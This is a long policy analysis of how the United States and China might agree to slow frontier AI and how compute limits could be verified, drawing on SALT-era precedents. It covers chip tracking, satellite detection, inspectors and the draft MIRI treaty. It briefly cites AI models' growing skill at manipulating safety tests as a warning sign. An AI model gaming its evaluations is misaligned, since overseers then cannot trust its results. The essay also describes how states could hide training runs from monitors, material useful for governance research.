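Beijing's public objection is therefore more to an American company and government setting the terms than to the idea that AI is dangerous. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, finds that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue and trust each other less.

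The Soviet Union reacted in much the same way to the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed when no other country had nuclear weapons. When the leading country proposes a limit, its rivals can see it as a way to keep the lead, whatever that country intends.

### What SALT suggests about unequal rivals

The Soviet Union avoided missile talks in 1967, when it was far behind the United States, and negotiated SALT seriously after it had nearly caught up. If China behaves the same way, American efforts to widen the lead in AI will delay a limit.

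In an interview with ChinaTalk, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a strong model, Amodei said he was concerned about a race in which the two countries were equally matched. A country that is well ahead can take time to be careful without its rival's agreement, which neither can do when they are level. SALT does not contradict this, because it was a deal between rivals and not a decision by one of them to slow down. A large American lead may make it easier for the United States to slow down alone but harder for the two countries to agree to slow down together.

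A government that is losing an arms race should usually be happy to stop it. The Soviets accepted tight limits on missile defences partly because American technology was ahead. Beijing's willingness to accept a limit on AI would depend on how far ahead or behind it left China.

Keep the same invented payoffs, and suppose that Washington thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning an open race while Beijing puts its own chance at 40 percent. They cannot both be right, but rivals can easily disagree in this way. A limit that leaves them level is again worth 0 to each. One that freezes the American lead is worth 5 to Washington and −5 to Beijing. Each government prefers the limit if it thinks the race carries a large enough risk of losing control:

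| Terms of the limit | Risk at which Washington prefers it | Risk at which Beijing prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries end up level | Above 5.7 percent | Any, even zero |
| The American lead is frozen | Above 0.9 percent | Above 3.1 percent |

If a limit freezes the lead, Washington needs much less fear of AI to sign, but Beijing needs more. Terms somewhere between the two would suit both governments if each put the risk above about 2 percent. If both put it below that, no split would satisfy both, because their combined confidence of winning is too high. The real percentages are unknown, but the example shows how the two governments could agree that AI is dangerous and still fail to agree on who should be ahead when they stop.

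*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. It concedes that the United States would lose its lead and risk exposing sensitive information, and that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets, but argues that racing would be worse. An American president would find such a treaty hard to defend. In 1972 the Senate objected to a Soviet lead in launchers even though the United States had more warheads. An equal limit on AI would require the United States to give up an advantage for less in return.

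SALT worked partly because each side was ahead in something different, and each could give up a race it expected to lose. The United States leads in frontier models and chips, while China's strengths are more in manufacturing and in using AI. A limit on frontier models alone would restrain the American advantage and leave China's mostly untouched. It should therefore appeal to Beijing more than the public reaction suggests, and Washington has reason to ask for something in exchange.

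### Chips as a threat and as an offer

Chips are Washington's main source of leverage. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

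In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the United States must be prepared to use the threat of throttling China to encourage a mutual limit, because they think China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In the invented example, if the threat lowered Beijing's payoff from racing by more than 3, Beijing would prefer even the frozen lead to racing, however small it thought the risk.

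Chip controls give Beijing a reason to sign a limit only if it expects them to end once it has signed. This makes it hard to use the same controls both to preserve a lead and to obtain a treaty. Kissinger wanted missile-defence sites that he could not justify militarily so that he could trade them away. Many supporters of chip controls do not intend to trade them away. Feith (2026), for example, told the Senate in June that America "must win the AI race with China" and that the controls were important to preserving its advantages. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten them. If Congress writes more of the controls into law, a president will have less to offer in return for a limit.

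Washington could also make the opposite mistake and relax its controls in exchange for a promise it could not check. China might then use the chips to catch up and race. A cautious bargain would release chips in stages as evidence of compliance came in, and Washington could stop if the evidence stopped coming. China would also risk less at each stage, since it would not have to accept a permanent limit before receiving anything. This resembles Larson's remedy of small agreements, although chips are hard to take back once delivered.

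### Agreeing on when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a way to avoid the argument over who is ahead. The U.S. and Chinese governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, AI's growing skill at manipulating safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was arriving faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

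The proposal requires little at the start. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can sign without expecting to give up much, because it expects the warning signs never to appear. Governments that disagree about the risk can therefore accept the same text. Wagman wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the better strategy, even though she does not expect verification to be perfect. This is the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

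If the warning sign is that a country's AI has just begun to do most of its own research, that country may also be the closest to a lasting lead, so it would have to stop when it had the most to lose. It would also be the first to know, because the sign would appear inside its own laboratories. Embedded evaluators might see it, but Wagman points out that evaluators inside a company do not solve the problem between rival states. The failure to ban MIRVs is an uncomfortable precedent, because Washington did not want to give up its lead in testing them.

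IFP recommends a more modest start, in which the American government would use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and would prepare ways to verify compliance. This could make a limit possible if the two countries' views of the danger changed, though it would not settle what each would give up.

### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. A state that saw a rival approaching dominance in AI could sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. If both expected this, neither would gain much by racing. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

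Critics, including Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The threatened nuclear retaliation would follow an attack that is hard to mistake, but sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeded, so leaders would be guessing how close it was. They might act against a harmless project or miss the dangerous one. A developer could also keep copies of its model elsewhere, in which case destroying a data centre would only delay the developer and might start a war.

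Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to build AI as capable as people, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This gives some support to Hendrycks and his co-authors, since a leader who expects such a response has less to gain from racing. But the threat of sabotage could also cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent, so it is better seen as a reason to want a limit than as a substitute for one.

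### Who accepts that a race would cost too much

Some Americans reject a limit. Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI arms control would be a serious mistake. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls a coordinated slowdown "an extremely complex process of AI arms control", because well-resourced laboratories in several countries would all have to take part. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would give up the competitive edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Such sceptics have a fair point, since the United States misjudged what the Soviet Union would gain by cheating on germ weapons, but an unlimited race could be unsafe even if a limit is hard to enforce.

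In the United States, researchers and company heads have accepted the case for restraint more fully than the government has. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call within a day or so. Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said he wanted to keep the American lead. Scott Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead of China. The administration accepts some precautions. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These steps apply to American companies and do not require the United States to give up its lead.

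Chinese officials speak more readily about losing control of AI, but they have not offered to slow down either. Beijing is calm about being a year or two behind, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* infers from this that its leaders do not really believe in superintelligence. That may be right, but a government that cannot buy enough chips might accept the gap because it has no choice.

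Expert warnings did not stop MIRVs in 1969 either. Congress had more influence over missile defence, because its reluctance to fund the American system led Pentagon leaders to favour a strict treaty. The American public may now be growing similarly reluctant about AI. In an Associated Press–NORC poll from early October, 64 percent of adults, including majorities in all political parties, said that AI was developing too fast (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). If Congress restricted American laboratories, officials who now oppose a limit would have a reason to want one that restricted Chinese laboratories too.

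## How a limit on AI training could be checked

If the United States restricted its AI laboratories, it would want to know whether China was restricting its own. Daley, who works on AI at Western University in Canada, uses a hypothetical agreement between the two countries as a test case. It would require anyone planning a training run above a set amount of compute to declare it in advance and let monitors follow it.

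This rule would give each country warning of what the other was doing, without stopping either from training anything. Both might want that warning if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large data centres to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint technical office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found discrepancies.

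Monitors would have to confirm that declared training runs were what their owners said they were, and that nobody was carrying out undeclared ones. The second task would be much harder, because it would mean showing that no such run was happening anywhere in a very large country.

### How much hardware a run needs

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer wants to finish a run of that size in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the data centre needs about 45 megawatts.

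The published figures for a real chip, Nvidia's H100, give a similar answer. The H100 is a common yardstick for computing capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists its top speed as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and treats half of that as realistic but optimistic. At half speed, the run needs about 26,000 H100s. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so the whole run would draw about 26 megawatts. Using lower-precision arithmetic roughly doubles the chip's speed, which would cut the requirement to 13,000 chips and 13 megawatts. Newer chips are faster than the H100 and would reduce the number needed further.

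### Counting the chips

The joint office would first need to know how many chips each country had. New chips would be easier to count because few companies can make them or the parts and machines they require. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and that in the worst case governments could halt production. Most of these companies are outside China, so this would work better for the chips China imports than for those Huawei makes at home, which monitors could track only with Beijing's help.

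Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it had located held only 15 percent of the total. It looked for large sites using public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for 30 training runs like the one in the example, though the missing chips probably have many different owners.

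Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to make sure the chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras, which requires no new technology but means letting foreigners in. Alternatively, each chip could exchange signals with servers around the world, and the time its replies took would show roughly where it was. This would reveal less about the data centre, but a government that extracted the secret key inside the chip could fake the replies. Existing chips are not secure enough to rule that out.

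### What a satellite can see

Whether training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 report quoted by CFR, depends on their size. A 45-megawatt data centre needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though its sample included only four of those. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a data centre of 0.1 megawatts fits in a shipping container.

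Electricity records could help identify AI data centres, because AI chips draw power steadily day and night, but aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. There are also many data centres to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A country can take satellite images of a site without anyone's permission, but it would need the local electricity company's help to get power records.

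These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government making a serious effort might be able to hide a facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although hiding the larger one would be difficult. They admit that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study using public data. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore looks risky but not impossible.

The bigger difficulty is that a satellite cannot show what a data centre is doing. SALT I limited missile silos, which have only one purpose. The same 32,000 chips could be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or analyse intelligence, and the data centre would look the same from above. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI chips are easy to find in large numbers, but their uses are hard to tell apart and are spread throughout the economy.

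### What the chips were doing

Monitors can't find out how a data centre has used its chips unless its owner cooperates. In one method, compute accounting, the owner keeps a register of every job, and the monitors check that the declared jobs leave too little chip time for a forbidden one.

A declared data centre with 50,000 of the chips in the example would provide about 18 million chip-days of work a year. An undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 2.9 million of those, so monitors could rule out such a run at that site if they confirmed what the chips were doing for about 84 percent of the year. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 98 percent. A developer might also be able to combine unaccounted-for time at several data centres, so even small gaps at one site matter.

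Confirming a declared job is the difficult part. Monitors could rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. To protect the developer's secrets, they would need to do this on a separate group of computers that both governments trusted, which does not yet exist. They could also compare the data centre's power use with what the declared jobs should have required, or attach devices that record the data passing between chips.

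Another option is to make training impractical without looking at the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during a big training run. This would suit data centres that only run finished models. The method needs physical access and small changes to existing equipment, but monitors would never have to see the owner's code.

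Monitors would also want to know what a declared training run was producing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checking most rules about models means establishing exactly which model, data and code a developer used. Monitors can then run whatever tests the agreement requires. The model, data and code are the most sensitive information a laboratory has.

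### Six layers, mostly unfinished

Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate layers of checks on large-scale AI work. The first uses security features inside the chips. The second and third use devices outside the chips, one to record data moving between them and the other to measure things like power use. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. Satellite images are only a supplement, because they reveal little about how the chips are used.

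The table combines their assessment with those of Scher and Thiergart, Koopmanschap and Barten, and the draft superintelligence agreement.

| Method | What it can show | Cooperation needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large data centres | None | In use |
| Production and sales records | Who received which chips | Chip companies and their governments | Partly usable now |
| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips are at a declared site | Access to the site | Usable now |
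| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Legal protection and access to staff | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | None | In use, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That a site cannot easily join a large training run | Access to the hardware | Needs small changes to existing technology |
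| Devices that record data between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Installation in the data centre | Small pilots |
| Power sensors and repeated jobs | Whether the declared work adds up | Sensors and a jointly trusted computer centre | Important technical problems unsolved |
| Security features in the chips | Where chips are and what they run | New or modified chips | Two to five years for versions that resist a state |

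Several layers of verification could make up for each other's weaknesses. If three layers each had a 60 percent chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 94 percent. But a government that chose loyal staff and kept them away from foreigners could weaken whistleblowing, interviews and espionage at once, which would make the combined chance lower than 94 percent.

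Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, outlined a plausible solution to every problem they identified. But they expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Some of that work has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm amodo describes its own pilot, which combines recording devices and repeated jobs on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its test system and publish the results, including failures. Checking a rack is much easier than checking a data centre with 32,000 chips and a hostile owner. In late November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, still found that the available methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing.

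### Inspectors instead of gadgets

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the two countries could put inspectors inside each other's frontier laboratories without waiting for any of this technology. The inspectors would have offices there, talk to staff, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of computer use. Companies already keep most of these records. A large secret training run inside an inspected laboratory would then be very hard to carry out.

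Inspectors could probably detect violations, at least inside laboratories they know about. Scher and Thiergart also think that inspectors' access can often make up for missing technology. But inspection would give each government an excellent view of its rival's most valuable research, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. The AI Frontiers article argues in reply that spies can steal those secrets anyway, so inspection would not change much.

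Governments still act as if the secrets can be protected. According to CFR, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Those people could use the models but not read the code behind them. An administration that considered even this too dangerous would be unlikely to let Chinese officials work inside the company. Governments might accept inspectors after a frightening accident, but for now inspection would be the hardest method to negotiate, even though it needs the least new technology.

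### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most detailed proposal goes much further than Daley's rule. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Scher, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as a complete treaty with commentary. It would ban large training runs instead of merely requiring governments to declare them:

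- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval in advance from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would be present at the site. The developer would have to show officials all its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

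Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups of chips. After that, they would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Factories that monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement would also ban research that would make AI more capable or make the agreement harder to enforce.

The rules work well together in theory. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small group of chips outside the system could do little harm with 2025 methods. But the limits are severe. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained one of its models with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded the proposed ban's threshold.

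Such low limits also make violations harder to detect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the size of the one in the example, would need about 320 chips for 90 days and less than half a megawatt, far too little for satellites to pick out. According to the draft's commentary, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but finding one with 1,000 is uncertain and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The agreement would therefore depend on sales records, police work and informants, and each government would rely on the other to search its own territory honestly.

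Its Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus. As drafted, this seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. The Biological Weapons Convention had the same weakness, because the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself in the Security Council. The other country would at least learn something from a refusal.

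Other proposals would be easier to monitor but would allow larger training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four that specify where a ban should begin, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A run at the top of that range would need about 320,000 of the example's chips and 450 megawatts. The limits differ by a factor of a thousand partly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model.

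### When training becomes cheaper

Whatever the threshold, it would not mean the same thing for long. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer calculations, and the draft agreement cites an estimate that the number falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP at first, the hardware needed to train it in 90 days shrinks like this:

| Efficiency gain | Compute | Chips | Power |
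|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

At the estimated rate, a model that needs a conspicuous data centre today could be trained in an ordinary-looking building two years from now. Based on the published H100 figures, a single threefold gain in efficiency would cut the power needed to below 10 megawatts. The developer would not be breaking the rules, because a run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is under the threshold for declaration.

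Progress can also come in jumps. One study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. AI may now be speeding up the search for such improvements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company's models are given code that trains a small AI model and try to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Anthropic's model made the code about three times faster on average, and by April 2026 a newer model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

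Gains that large are unlikely to carry over directly to frontier training. The chips in the example already reach about 40 percent of the H100's top speed, so better code could make them at most two and a half times faster unless it also reduced the number of calculations. Still, the test suggests that assuming a threefold gain a year may be too cautious.

The obvious answer is to keep lowering the threshold. Under the draft agreement, the head of its technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it. The two countries would have to agree to a new threshold every year or so, and each one would cover more companies and smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls. Monitoring the chips that inspectors already know about would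 become more expensive but, unlike the search, would not become impossible.

The draft would therefore restrict research as well as training. Its authors dislike the idea but see no alternative, since better methods could undo a limit on compute alone. Restrictions on research would be even harder to check than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that violators might do forbidden research on a few secret chips and then use what they learned in a large, monitored run. Reviewing the code of monitored runs could expose this, but not if both the research and the training stayed hidden.

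### How monitoring can feed suspicion

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an AI agreement harder to reach, because the information that proves compliance also reveals secrets. To check that a training run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask for a list of chips, a plan of how they connect and a log of when they were in use. A rival could use these records to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its equipment is, which sites do military work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis.

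Governments that fear exposing secrets will limit what they hand over, which leaves more doubt about whether they are complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can point to that doubt and insist on stricter checks. Stricter checks would expose more secrets, so the government being checked becomes even more reluctant to share. Daley thinks AI will speed up this cycle. Software that is good at spotting a hidden training run is also good at inferring secrets from harmless-looking data, and a rival can store the data until it has better software. A government deciding what to release therefore has to consider what future software might reveal.

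In the test ban talks, neither of the proposed numbers of inspections, three and seven, followed from the science. In an AI agreement, the two governments would similarly have to decide how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents could then describe one more way to cheat and call the whole system unverifiable, as opponents of the test ban did.

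The cycle Daley describes is a danger more than an established pattern, since nobody has tried to monitor frontier AI in this way. The history of missile arms control gives some reason to doubt that the cycle must continue. Better satellites made SALT I easier to reach, and in 1987 the United States reduced its demands for inspections once it realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights. However, satellites helped partly because they could observe without entering a site, and the most useful information about AI training is inside the data centre.

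### Separating the signal from the secrets

Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. An agreement should separate the information monitors need from everything around it and let the inspected country check what the monitors have collected, kept and passed on, because their promise to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough.

In the example, the other government needs to know only whether anyone has exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP without declaring it, but an hourly log of 50,000 chips would contain 36 million entries a month. A sealed device could read the log inside the data centre and send out a single "yes" or "no". The neutron detectors used under the INF Treaty protected warhead designs in a similar way.

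Both sides would have to trust the device. The monitors would worry that the owner had tampered with it, and the owner would worry that it was secretly sending out more than one word. Engineers from both countries could examine the design together, and cryptographers can construct zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Daley notes that researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He says it is still "conjecture" whether this would work across a whole country, against a government trying to defeat it. Even with a perfect device, a rival could learn things in other ways, and the two governments would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

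Daley also wants the two countries to test possible verification systems together before they negotiate. They would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, let independent teams repeat the work, and publish how uncertain the results were, but not instructions for cheating. Opponents would then find it harder to invent a new technical objection each time an agreement came close. Seismologists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests, but AI is moving too fast for that, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

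### What counting compute misses

Even a perfect count of training compute would be only a rough guide to what a model can do. More efficient training methods can produce a better model with the same compute, and a reasoning model can solve harder problems without a new training run if it uses more compute on each answer. A country could therefore gain important abilities without declaring anything.

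According to the draft agreement, it would be better to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing it afterwards may be too late. Inspectors also cannot look inside a model to establish whether it is dangerous, because the methods for doing so do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept, as Fujimoto and Benz explain. Daley defends compute as a warning sign that is useful for now, because a large training run needs chips, power and planning, and so leaves evidence before the model is finished. He expects that negotiators will have to change what they measure as the technology changes.

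Timing is a more serious problem. The run in the example takes 90 days, which is also the longest gap the draft agreement allows between governments' updates to the register. A monitor who relied on the register alone might learn about the run only after it had ended, so the draft also provides for on-site inspectors. A data centre with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in 29 days. Detecting a run months late would matter little if the other side could catch up, but any delay would be too long if the cheater gained a lasting lead worth more than the agreement.

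A government could also cheat openly. If it expelled the inspectors and used a million declared chips to train one model, the run would in principle take three days, although connecting so many chips would be very difficult. By contrast, the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar was still not useful after years of work. The draft acknowledges that keeping AI chips makes a sudden breakout faster, and that destroying the chips and their factories might give the world a decade or more of warning. It keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

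Finally, a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the other side destroy its missiles, but nobody could confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a model. Daley concludes that monitors must follow training runs as they happen, and that the two governments must agree beforehand on a quick way to challenge a suspicious one. They would also need to settle the penalties in advance, starting with closer inspection or the loss of access to the other country's market.
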